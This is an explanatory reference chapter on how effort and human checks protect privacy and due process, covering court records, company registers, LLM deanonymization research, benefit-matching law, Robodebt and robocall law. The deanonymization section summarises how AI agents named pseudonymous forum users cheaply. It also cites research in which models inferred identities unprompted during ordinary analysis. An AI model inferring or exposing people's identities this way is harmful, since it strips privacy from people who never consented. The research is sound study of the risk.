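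Like the mosaic theory, the ruling treats a collection as more revealing than its parts, but it protects people much less. The FBI kept the collection, and police forces and banks could still use it. The ruling covers only what federal agencies must release, so a private company could still send people to the courthouses, copy the files and sell its own summaries. People were protected from this only as long as it was too expensive to do.

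### What makes information obscure online

Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) applied the idea to the internet, where courts had tended to treat anything a stranger could reach as public. They define information as obscure if it lacks at least one of four things that a reader needs to find or understand it:

- search visibility, so that a search engine leads to it
- unprotected access, with no password or privacy setting in the way
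- identification, so that a reader can tell whom it concerns
- clarity, so that a reader who finds it can understand it (a private joke may fail here)

Obscurity in this sense is a matter of degree. An essay from Stanford CIS (2013) concedes that determined people with the right tools will always get through, but says that the effort deters less committed people. The concession is serious because a stalker will put in more effort than a bored neighbour. Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, concluded that reforms of government surveillance should add friction and inefficiency through legal steps such as warrants or technology such as strong encryption.

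### Immigration files at the courthouse

American federal courts put most of their filings online through a system called PACER. Rule 5.2(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force since December 2007, limits remote access to the files in Social Security benefit appeals and immigration cases. The parties and their lawyers can read the whole file from anywhere. According to the text in EDRM's *Rule 5.2*, other people can read the whole file electronically at the courthouse, but remotely they can read only the docket, which lists the filings, and the court's orders and opinions. A judge can order otherwise.

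The rule therefore still requires a trip to the courthouse to see a file that already exists in electronic form. The judiciary's rules committee explained that these cases often contain sensitive information and that there are a great many filings (quoted in American Immigration Council, 2009). A benefits file may hold years of medical records, and an asylum file may describe torture or name relatives who are still in danger.

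Restrictions on remote access to immigration-related court records make immigration enforcement harder to follow. According to *Remote Access Restrictions to Immigration-Related Court Records* (2026), a note in the *Fordham Law Review*, journalists have to go to the courthouse, hire someone to go for them, or ask the court to lift the restrictions. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press has asked the federal courts' policymaking body to remove them, and notes that the courthouse is open only during business hours.

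The privacy interest and the public interest concern the same documents. The rule protects an asylum seeker when it slows a stranger who wants their medical history, but it is closer to sludge when it slows a reporter who wants to know how the government treats detainees. The justices shielded rap sheets partly because those records show little about the government's conduct, but an immigration file often shows a good deal about it.

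People have also found a way around the rule. Habeas Dockets, a project that gathers these documents, asks volunteers to visit courthouse terminals, print the filings it wants, scan them and upload the copies. Once a copy is online, other readers can get it without visiting the courthouse, so the rule only makes the first copy harder to obtain.

### Company owners and criminal judgments in Europe

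European courts have gone further and restricted who may have the records at all. A 2018 EU directive required member states to open their registers of beneficial owners, the people who really own or control companies, to any member of the public. Previously, people outside the authorities and the financial sector had to show a "legitimate interest". According to the directive's preamble, which the Court of Justice of the European Union reproduced in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), public access would let journalists and civil society groups scrutinise companies, and let anyone about to do business with a company find out who was behind it. States could charge a fee, require online registration, and hide owners who faced a risk such as kidnapping or blackmail.

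A company called Sovim and the owner of a property company sued after Luxembourg's register refused to restrict access to their information. In November 2022 the Court declared the public-access provision invalid. According to eucrim's *No unrestricted access to data of beneficial owners*, the judges accepted that open registers could help against money laundering but found that they intruded on privacy more than was strictly necessary. The judges held that the difficulty of defining "legitimate interest" under the old rule did not justify giving everybody access. They also found that optional registration and exemptions did not strike a proper balance. Registration adds a little effort and leaves a record of who looked, but it doesn't require people to give a reason.

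Sweden had a stronger tradition of openness. Its constitution gives everyone access to official documents, and courts used to hand over criminal judgments even when someone requested them in bulk. Companies built searchable databases from the judgments and obtained publishing certificates, which gave the databases constitutional protection and, under Swedish law at the time, exempted them from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

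In Sweden, *The Supreme Court Decision Ä 3457-24* (2025) changed this by four votes to three. The news agency Siren had asked an appeal court for a large number of judgments, indictments and other papers. The majority relied on a secrecy provision, which has existed in some form since 1973, that depends on what the recipient is likely to do with the data. A judgment that is normally public when requested alone can therefore become secret as part of a bulk request. The Court gave Siren the documents on condition that it does not let customers obtain or search for people's names, identity numbers or addresses in them. Siren can still name people in its news articles. Two of the dissenters objected that an important precedent for the majority, an EU ruling on Latvian drivers' penalty records, had not involved freedom of expression.

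Several decisions in 2026 confirmed the new direction. In June, Gräsberg (2026), in *Experten om HD:s färska databasavgörande*, reported a further Supreme Court ruling, about the legal-technology firm Qura, that covered sensitive personal data as well as data about crimes. In July the EU court considered Lexbase, a Swedish service that sells searches for people who have been through criminal proceedings. A man convicted in 2011 had sued it for damages. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-199/24* (2026), putting convictions online for payment is not in principle journalism, which involves an editorial policy and verified facts. Sweden therefore cannot limit people in such databases to suing for defamation. According to Eriksson (2026), in *Efter förhandsavgörandet*, the man's claim went back to the Swedish district court in October. Karpmyr (2026), in *IMY*,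 reports that on 3 November the Swedish privacy authority reprimanded Lexbase and three similar services, Krimfup, MrKoll and Upplysning, and told them they must follow the GDPR despite their certificates.

### Naming pseudonymous writers for a few dollars

Courts can restrict a register, but much of what people write about themselves is already on public websites under a pseudonym. Most of these people stayed anonymous only because nobody would spend hours working out who they were. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models remove that protection.

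Their main test used 338 members of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts. They gave each summary to an AI agent, which searched the web and proposed a name or gave up. In other tests, models had to find the right account in a large pool or match two halves of one person's activity. "Precision" in the table is the share of proposed answers that were right.

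| People | Task | Share correctly identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | Find the person on the open web | 67% | 90% |
| 33 scientists in published interviews | Find the person on the open web | 27% | 82% |
| 987 LinkedIn members | Pick the person's account from 89,000 on Hacker News | 45% | 99% |
| 9,781 film fans on Reddit | Match posts in one film forum to posts in others | 2.8% | 99% |
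| 5,000 Reddit users | Match old comments to newer ones, among 10,000 users | About 33% | 99% |

An older statistical method identified 0.1 per cent of the LinkedIn members at the same precision. It needed structured data, such as film ratings, whereas language models can work from ordinary prose. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), the need for expertise, engineering for each new task and a great deal of labour used to limit such attacks.

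The agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. Counting failures, each correct name in the Hacker News test cost about $1.50 to $6. Three hours of an investigator's time at $50 an hour would cost $150. If the gain from naming someone averages $5 and follows the earlier model's curve, almost nobody is worth identifying at $150, but about 30% of people are at $6. Lermen and colleagues also argue that the change is mainly in cost, because a skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues the agent used.

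The study has limits as a test of how exposed people are, and the researchers acknowledge most of them. People who link a pseudonym to a LinkedIn page are not trying hard to hide, and the researchers say that these profiles are much easier to identify than most. They also had to judge by hand whether the matches for the scientists were right. Success also depended heavily on how much a person had written. At 90 per cent precision, the models matched 3.1 per cent of the film fans who had mentioned one film in both halves of their activity, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

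Another limit is that almost every test assumed that the right answer was there to find. In practice many targets leave no trace under their own name. The study gives a formula for this, which in simpler letters is

precision = st / (st + sw + (1 − s)u)

where s is the share of targets who can be found at all, t is the share of those whom the attack names correctly, w is the share of them whom it names wrongly, and u is the share of unfindable people for whom it proposes a name anyway. Suppose t is 50 per cent and both w and u are 2 per cent. If everyone can be found, 96 per cent of the names are right. If only one target in a hundred can be found, 20 per cent are right, and the other 80 per cent point to people who did not write the posts.

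An attacker can be more certain of each name by naming fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one target in 10,000 were findable, their method would still find about 9 per cent of the findable people at 90 per cent precision. This estimate is shaky because that precision requires wrongly naming only about one unfindable person in a million, and they tested the method on only 5,000.

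*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), a later study of chatbot users, matched anonymous conversations to known users by a simpler method and found lower rates in its larger sample. It re-identified 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 people in a set of programming chats, but at most 10 per cent of 500 to 1,500 people in a general set. Tools that rewrite a user's text to disguise it made almost no difference. Ten per cent of the users on a large platform would still be a great many people, and users can't tell in advance whether they would be among them.

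Together, the results suggest that three of Hartzog and Stutzman's four factors now offer weak protection. A language model can work out who a text is about and what an obscure remark means, and it can keep searching long after a person would have given up. But it cannot read a file it has no access to, so Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting bulk downloads. They doubt that AI companies can block the attack, because each step looks like harmless summarising or searching. There may also be no attacker to catch, since *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites research in which models inferred people's identities during ordinary analysis without being told to.

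### Who can afford to search

The case against practical obscurity is that it limits information to people with money and persistence, and neither is a good sign that their purpose is harmless. If copying a county's criminal files costs $5,000, a screening company that sells 10,000 reports from them spends 50 cents per report on copying. A tenant who wants to check one landlord has to go and see the files herself and probably won't bother, while the landlord can buy a report on her.

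The email puzzle that Dwork and Naor proposed would burden spammers most, because a sender has to solve a new one for each message. With public records, most of the work comes at the start, when a company collects them, and each reuse of its copies takes little more. Obscurity therefore burdens the occasional reader more, per use, than the bulk collector it is meant to stop. Volume also doesn't separate good uses from bad here, because a reporter checking whether a judge sentences fairly needs thousands of files, just as a data broker does.

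Creditors and anti-corruption groups have a similar complaint about company registers. A supplier may want to know who owns a customer before giving credit, and owners who are laundering money have the strongest reason to hide their ownership. Conventus Law reported that several European registers went offline by late afternoon on the day of the 2022 ruling. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Public Beneficial Ownership* called the ruling a serious setback. It acknowledged that the Court regards groups working on money laundering as having a legitimate interest in principle, but objected that academics, bloggers and other organisations also expose wrongdoing. This is good evidence of who lost automatic access, though it doesn't show how many investigations failed as a result.

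### Access for a stated purpose

Defenders of obscurity can reply that a database need not be either fully open or locked. Burke (2026), a lawyer at the Reporters Committee, proposed a standing order for federal courts in Pennsylvania that would limit remote access to an immigration file for ten days and then lift the limits, except for required redactions. This would let reporters work from home and protect immigrants as long as somebody redacts the files thoroughly. But the committee that wrote Rule 5.2(c) cited the volume of filings as a reason for limiting remote access.

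The Swedish condition lets Siren have the records in bulk but restricts what it may pass on. This deals with the copying problem that Rule 5.2(c) leaves open, at least while Siren complies. The EU instead asks why someone wants the information. A 2024 EU directive treats journalists and anti-money-laundering groups as having a legitimate interest, which addresses part of the critics' complaint. The US could not easily do the same for federal agencies' records without changing the Freedom of Information Act, because the Supreme Court has read the Act as giving a reporter no better claim than a curious neighbour.

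Asking people to state a purpose also has drawbacks. An official has to spend time reading the request, and an investigator has to disclose what she is looking into. The preamble to the 2018 directive even suggested that states might inform owners of who had requested their information, which would warn a money launderer that a journalist was interested.

Somebody also has to decide who counts as a journalist. *Nyhetsbyrå nekas få ut handlingar* (Kindbom, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Swedish administrative appeal court refused to give a news agency files from the prosecution service, citing the Lexbase judgment among other reasons. The agency apparently planned to have AI write its articles about criminal cases, and the court did not accept this as journalism. A reporter who reads fifty judgments and writes about one is easy to classify as a journalist, but software that turns all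 fifty into articles could give readers much the same information that Lexbase sells.

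## Checking database matches by hand before cutting benefits

Computer matching means using a computer to find people who appear in two sets of records, then acting on the matches. A welfare agency might compare its list of claimants with a list of employees and question anyone who is drawing unemployment benefit while earning a salary. The rules on gun records and court files limit who may search or collect information, but in computer matching the government already holds both files, so the law limits what officials may do to a person because of a match.

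*Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a guide for Congress, describes Project Match, an early and well-known American example. In 1977, the federal welfare department compared the government payroll with welfare records to find employees who were receiving improper payments. Matches like this can be wrong because two people share a name, a clerk mistyped a number, or the salary started a month after the benefit stopped. By the 1980s, Congress worried that people were losing benefits through such errors, and it did not know how many matches agencies were running.

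### Five steps before a benefit stops

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 adds steps when government agencies compare records by computer to check eligibility for federal benefits, recover benefit debts or examine federal payrolls. It applies to matches that other laws allow and does not authorise any itself. The Act's text, in the Department of Justice's *The Privacy Act of 1974*, sets out five main steps.

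| Step | What the agencies must do | Function of the friction |
|---|---|---|
| Written agreement | State the purpose, legal authority, records and expected savings, send Congress a copy and wait 30 days | Price and delay |
| Review board | Get approval from a "data integrity board" of senior officials, normally after a cost-benefit analysis | Human witness |
| Independent verification | Investigate and confirm the facts about each person before acting against them | Price per person, and so volume |
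| Notice | Tell the person what the agency found and how to contest it | A second witness, the person concerned |
| Time to contest | Wait for the benefit programme's own response period, or 30 days if it has none | Delay |

The agreement and the board cost about the same however many people the match covers. If they take $100,000 of staff time (an illustrative figure), that is $100 per person for a thousand people and ten cents per person for a million. Of the five steps, only verification keeps the cost of accusing each additional person from falling to almost nothing. If it takes an hour per person, a million matches would occupy more than 500 officials for a year, so an agency has to choose which matches to pursue.

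Verification must cover, where relevant, the amount of income, whether the person actually had access to it, and when they had it. In 1990, when Congress was relaxing the rule, a House committee wrote that the aim was to ensure that people's rights "are not affected automatically by computers without human involvement". Since then, a board has been able to waive verification if the data show only who someone is and what benefits the other agency paid them, and the board is highly confident that the data are accurate.

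There is some evidence that checking matches by hand matters. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (2014) cites a policy analyst's account of what happened when Alabama began checking the citizenship of applicants for public health insurance against Social Security records. In the first year, the match wrongly flagged more than 1,000 children, who would have lost their benefits if nobody had verified the results.

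### Exemptions, and boards that approve everything

The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and many matches fall outside it. It exempts matches for statistical research, tax administration, security clearances and criminal investigations of a named person. Congress exempted the health department's searches for fraud in 2010 and matches by inspectors general, the agencies' internal auditors, in 2016. The Act also doesn't cover matches with commercial data or, in most cases, matches an agency runs entirely within its own records.

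It is also unclear whether looking up one person at a time counts as matching, and GAO found in 2014 that agencies disagreed about it. An agency that looks up a million people individually has in effect run a match, and software can do that as easily as it can compare two lists.

The boards have been the weakest part of the system. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found that the new process had not led the boards to cancel or refuse a single match, and found no evidence that privacy affected their decisions. An Australian commentary, Clarke and Dixon's *Computer-Matching* (1994), called the American controls "largely ignored". Twenty years later, GAO examined 82 agreements at seven agencies. The boards had approved all of them, although only 2 of the 68 cost-benefit analyses contained all the key elements. One analysis from the agriculture department had no estimate of costs or benefits.

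Although this looks like rubber-stamping, the boards may have had an effect without refusing any matches, because agencies may have held back their worst ideas. Agencies certainly proposed fewer matches. Officials told GAO that a new agreement took nine or ten months at the education department and about a year at the Social Security Administration. Agreements expired after 18 months unless the board extended them for another year. Inspectors general at four agencies said this deterred them from matching at all, and the watchdog group POGO has made the same complaint on their behalf. The process was discouraging fraud investigators, but nobody could show that it discouraged bad matches in particular.

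Nobody can say how large the problem is, because the government keeps no central list of matches. Ortiz notes that Congress ended the main report on matches in the 1990s as part of a drive to cut paperwork.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia provides the best-known example of an agency removing the manual check. For years, its Department of Human Services had compared what benefit claimants reported earning with what their employers reported to the tax office, and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. According to the official account reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the department selected about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment, and a compliance officer checked each one.

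In 2015 the government introduced a cheaper system, later known as Robodebt, as a budget measure to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The number of reviews reportedly rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. The department now asked the claimant to explain the discrepancy, and if it did not get the details it wanted, it estimated the debt by income averaging.

The tax data gave a person's total pay for a year or for a spell of employment, but the benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. The system therefore averaged the total over the fortnights in that period and assumed the person had earned the same amount in each one.

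In a simplified example with invented figures, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman is out of work for the first half of the year and claims the benefit. She has a job in the second half and claims nothing.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| What averaging assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
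| Benefit she correctly received | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due according to averaging | A$50 | She made no claim |

She reported everything honestly and owes nothing. But the system calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so it bills her A$5,850.

The method could also understate what dishonest people owe. A man who claims the benefit all year and hides 13 fortnights of work at A$300 each has been overpaid A$1,300. Averaging spreads his A$3,900 over 26 fortnights at A$150 each. Most of each A$150 falls below the A$100 threshold, so his calculated debt is only A$650.

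The department sent debt collectors after people who did not respond, and could take the money from their tax refunds. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's later statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

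### The Royal Commission and the compensation

The scheme continued long after people had pointed out the error. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful at about the same time.

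A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", and that the department's use of averaging neither gave accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income. It also heard that officials had ignored advice and serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* makes 57 recommendations, including one, according to The Standard, for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. A sealed chapter refers individuals for civil and criminal prosecution.

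The first class action was settled in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily. Compensation was A$112 million of this, and most of the rest was refunds and cancelled debts. The claimants' lawyers went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, more than all the unlawful debts the scheme raised.

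In September the government introduced a bill to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that it passed within about a week. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the payments are due before the end of 2026.

### A wrong formula or a missing check

The department may have caused the harm by using a bad formula or by no longer having a person look at each case, and these two explanations lead to different predictions.

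| | If the formula was to blame | If the missing check was to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Who received false debts | People whose earnings varied during the year | Anyone whose records were wrong or misleading |
| Automating with the true pay for each fortnight | Would have removed nearly all false debts | Would have left many in place |
| Averaging, but with an officer checking each case | Would have left the false debts in place | Would have removed most of them |

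The debts were false because the formula averaged annual pay over 26 fortnights. Averaging changes nothing for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so the errors fell on casual workers, students and people who moved between work and benefits, the people one would expect to find in a benefit agency's files. The court and the Royal Commission both condemned the method itself, and an officer who mechanically divided annual pay by 26 would have produced the same false debts.

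But the older system had used much the same tax data, with the same gaps, and nothing comparable followed. This suggests that crude data did little damage as long as officers used them only to decide where to look. The comparison is not a clean test, because the older system also handled far fewer cases and chose the most suspicious ones. Even so, the officers' checks and the smaller, more selective caseload are overlapping explanations. Annual pay does not show which fortnights a person worked, so an officer used to have to find out, and the department adopted the formula as a substitute for that work.

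The work of checking passed to the claimants, who had to find payslips that could be several years old to prove that they owed nothing. This paperwork was sludge, and many presumably paid because contesting a debt of A$2,000 was not worth the effort.

The increase in reviews turned the error into a disaster for three reasons. First, more reviews produced more false debts. If averaging gets one case in four wrong (an invented rate), 20,000 reviews a year produce 5,000 false debts, and 20,000 a week produce 260,000 a year. Second, the error rate probably rose. The officers had started with the files most likely to show a real overpayment, so extending the reviews to weaker cases would have brought in a larger share of honest people. Third, the tribunals and telephone lines that might have corrected the errors did not grow fiftyfold along with the reviews.

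Cheaper reviews also made small discrepancies worth pursuing, as the cost model at the beginning of this reference predicts. So most of the people the department pursued were people it would previously have left alone.

Having people witness the harm would not have been enough to stop it. The Australian government's statement on the report says public servants were among those who repeatedly raised concerns, which ministers dismissed or ignored. An official who can only complain about a scheme has much less power than one who must approve each debt before it goes out.

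American law would have prohibited Robodebt's central step, because the 1988 Act requires an agency to confirm when a person had the income, and Robodebt assumed this by averaging. The board could not have waived the requirement, since wages are not benefits paid by another agency. The Act also forbids an agency to keep supplying data if it has reason to believe that the agency receiving it isn't verifying matches. However, Robodebt was also unlawful in Australia, and it still ran for more than four years.

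### The order against "information silos"

The US federal government has recently moved away from keeping records separate. On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025) to remove "unnecessary barriers" to government data. According to the White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2025), agency heads must give federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and authorise agencies to share and consolidate them. They must also secure "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill to write the order into law, went to committee that December.

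The government argues that separate files hide overpayments and fraud and make agencies duplicate work. There is good evidence for the first claim. GAO's 2014 report quotes a congressional committee chairman who credited matching with finding more than 720,000 prison inmates improperly receiving benefits between 1997 and 2009, which contributed to billions of dollars in savings. Separate records also let people claim the same benefit in two states at taxpayers' expense. New York was saving an average of $62 million a year through a system that compares benefit rolls between states. Sharing records can also spare honest applicants from giving the same information twice.

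These savings show that matching is useful, but agencies achieved them before the order, and they don't show that verification was the obstacle. The officials who spoke to GAO complained mainly about the months spent on agreements and board reviews. Congress had already eased those requirements for matches aimed at improper payments with a 2013 law that gave boards 60 days to decide and let approvals last up to three years. Shortening the approval process further would address much of the government's complaint with little loss, since the boards hardly ever refuse. Dropping verification would save more money at first, as it did in Australia.

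The Act mostly exempts matches within one agency's own records, so moving two files into the same agency could exempt later comparisons between them. The agency would still need legal authority to obtain the second file, but after that it might not need an agreement, a board or a check on each match.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

POGO has complained about the 1988 Act, but it argues that the order is not about efficiency and serves deportation at the expense of privacy. The main test so far concerns an agreement under which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Many immigrants without legal status pay tax, so the IRS may have addresses for them that ICE lacks.

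The 1988 Act offers little protection here because it covers matches about benefits and federal employees, not deportation. The challengers relied instead on the confidentiality of tax records. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked the sharing. On 8 September 2026 a three-judge appeals panel unanimously upheld her order (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). According to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, the panel held that the challengers had the right to sue and that the arrangement probably violates the law. The ruling is preliminary, so the case continues while the block remains in place.

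The details show how a manual check can fail without anyone repealing it. An agency that asks the IRS for this kind of information has to supply the taxpayer's name and address. This makes it hard to locate people in bulk using tax files, because the agency must already have some idea where each person lives. The judge had earlier found that the IRS broke the law more than 40,000 times. According to a Courthouse News summary posted by lamplighter (2026), in *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful*, the IRS handed over addresses even when ICE had entered random numbers as the postal code. A clerk who read a few dozen of these requests would probably have noticed. The address requirement still applied, but it protected nobody if a computer accepted any entry.

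### Who has to do the verifying

The 1988 Act requires "the agency" to verify a match independently. The House committee wanted human involvement, but the Act doesn't explicitly require a person to do the work. An AI agent could now read payslips, write to employers and establish which fortnights someone worked, perhaps for less than a dollar a case. If Robodebt's only problem was its formula, this would be a great improvement, because the agency would have the true figures and honest claimants would not have to search for old documents.

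It would also remove the limit that officers' time puts on how many people an agency can accuse. Suppose the AI agent is much better than averaging and wrongly confirms only one debt in a hundred. At 20,000 cases a week, it would still confirm more than 10,000 false debts a year, twice as many as a method that was wrong a quarter of the time would have produced at the older volume. The main protection left would be the notice and the 30 days to reply, which work only if the claimant opens the letter, understands it and has the evidence to answer.

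## The robocall law and the requirement that a person dial

American law has also relied on the few seconds of effort it takes to dial a phone number. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a company needs a person's consent before it calls their mobile phone with certain automatic equipment or with a recorded or artificial voice. It often needs no consent if a worker dials the number and speaks. For almost twenty years, regulators and judges therefore argued about how much of the dialling a person had to do. The Supreme Court ended most of that argument in 2021 by reading the Act's definition of the equipment so narrowly that few modern systems meet it.

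### What the Act forbids

The Act contains two separate bans. Without the owner's prior consent, a caller may not use an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler, to call a mobile phone, or play an artificial or prerecorded voice to it. Emergency calls are exempt. Courts have also applied the autodialler ban to text messages. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* (2011) defines an autodialler as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers" for calling, "using a random or sequential number generator", and then dial them.

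This definition fits the machines telemarketers used in 1991, which generated phone numbers at random or in sequence. The machines called hospital wards and emergency lines, and could occupy every line of a business whose numbers were consecutive. Midland Credit Management (2020), a debt buyer, stressed this history when it asked the Supreme Court to read the definition narrowly.

Anyone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500 without proving a loss. Few people would otherwise go to court over a few seconds of annoyance. The sum rises to $1,500 if the caller broke the law "willfully" or "knowingly", according to the debt collectors' association ACA International.

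### Clicking instead of dialling

By the early 2000s many callers no longer made up numbers. They used predictive diallers, which work through a list of customers or prospects and time the calls so that a worker is likely to be free when someone answers. These machines did not obviously fit the definition, but in 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which makes rules under the Act, decided that they were autodiallers because their basic function was still to dial without human intervention. Courts adopted "without human intervention" as a test, so if a person did enough of the work, the system was not an autodialler and its owner could call without consent.

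The test worked like a mandatory human step for any company that lacked consent, although Congress had not written one into the Act. Companies responded by adding as little human work as they thought a judge would accept. In a "click to dial" system, software chooses the number and a worker presses a button to launch the call. One product, LiveVox's Human Call Initiator, used "clicker agents" who launched the calls one at a time while other workers spoke to the people who answered. In *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery* (2016), a federal judge in Florida held that LiveVox's system was not an autodialler, and several other trial judges agreed.

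Having a person click to launch each call preserved little of the cost of dialing by hand. At an illustrative wage of $15 an hour, a worker who looks up and dials one number a minute costs 25 cents per call, while one who clicks every five seconds costs about 2 cents. The clicker is also a poor witness, because she sees only a number on a screen and never hears the conversation, and she has no reason to refuse.

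In *Duran v. La Boom Disco* (2020), a New York nightclub had sent a man hundreds of texts through programs that let an employee write a message, choose a list and press send. The federal appeals court in New York held that pressing send is not dialling, so the programs were autodiallers. Earlier that year, the appeals court in Chicago had held that the system AT&T used for customer surveys was not an autodialler, because AT&T took the numbers from its own records. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Amy Coney Barrett, then a judge on that court, blamed "awkward statutory wording" combined with changes in technology.

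### Facebook v. Duguid

In 2014 Facebook began texting login alerts to Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account. The texts continued after he asked the company to stop. The number's previous owner may have given it to Facebook. The company's system stored phone numbers and texted them automatically when it detected an unfamiliar login, but it did not generate numbers.

Whether Duguid had a claim depended on which verb the words about the number generator belong to. JD Supra sets out the dispute:

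- Duguid attached them only to "produce". Any machine that stores numbers and dials them automatically would then be an autodialler.
- Facebook attached them to both "store" and "produce". A machine would then have to use a random or sequential number generator either way.

Duguid could point out that number generators produce numbers and do not naturally store them. Facebook relied on the usual rule that a phrase at the end of a list modifies the whole list, and on the comma before "using". Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a teacher who tells students not to complete or check their homework, using homework-help websites. Nobody would think the teacher had forbidden them to complete their homework at all.

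All nine justices ruled for Facebook in April 2021. Sotomayor held that the capacity to use such a generator is a "necessary feature" of an autodialler, and Justice Alito agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning (Romoser, 2021, *Court says Facebook did not violate anti-spam law*). She also wrote, according to Courthouse News, that Duguid's reading would cover "virtually all modern cell phones", since they store numbers and can dial them. Under that reading, someone whose phone sent automatic replies could owe $500 for each one.

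Duguid had proposed a human intervention test to exclude ordinary phones. The Court declined to adopt it because every machine needs some human action, and judges would have to decide how much automation was too much. This decision removed most of the legal reason for using clickers.

Most modern diallers fell outside the definition because hardly any business wants to call random people. Banks, debt collectors and shops call people on their lists. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) told its clients that a machine that only stores such a list and dials it automatically is not an autodialler. The privacy group EPIC argued in *Evans v. Ocwen* (2022), a brief to another appeals court, that the Act refers to a "number generator" and not a telephone number generator, so a machine could qualify without making up phone numbers. The Ninth Circuit, whose decision for Duguid the Supreme Court had reversed,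 rejected a similar argument in *Borden v. eFinancial* later that year.

### Naming a machine or naming an act

The autodialler ban failed because Congress had defined autodiallers by how machines chose numbers in 1991. People dislike unwanted calls that cost the caller almost nothing, whether the numbers come from a generator or a spreadsheet. The FCC kept the ban effective by reinterpreting it, until the Supreme Court returned to the text of the law.

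The same sentence of the Act also bans artificial and prerecorded voices. That ban survived because it covers what the caller plays to the recipient rather than how the caller's equipment works. Sotomayor cited it in reply to the warning that her ruling would lead to a flood of robocalls. The rider on gun records lasts for a similar reason, since it forbids electronic retrieval by name regardless of the program used.

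A broader definition can lead to more lawsuits. In 2021 Florida restricted sales calls made with an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of numbers, which covered stored lists. Many lawsuits followed, and in 2023 the legislature changed "or" to "and", so that the law applies only to systems that do both.

Banning a specific act also leaves gaps. An AI agent could write a different text message to each person on a stored list without using an autodialler or an artificial voice. A cap on automated messages might cover this. The closest existing rule is the National Do Not Call Registry, which forbids most sales calls to registered numbers, even when a person dials. People had registered about 258.5 million numbers by September 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission's annual *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). But the registry exempts groups that raise money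 for charity or politics, and courts disagree about whether its protections cover texts.

### AI voices

In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the primary and save their votes for November. The FCC responded on 8 February with *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling that brought such voices under the 1991 Act. Congress did not have to amend the Act, because its word "artificial" already described them.

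AI robocalls are legal under the same conditions as other artificial or recorded calls, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out, although many headlines said the FCC had made them illegal. Telemarketing calls of this kind require written consent, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

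Adding a worker does not help the caller here the way it did with dialling. At some call centres, an agent listens to the conversation and plays recorded replies from a "soundboard". Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that the FCC confirmed its earlier view that these calls need consent even though a live agent picks every recording.

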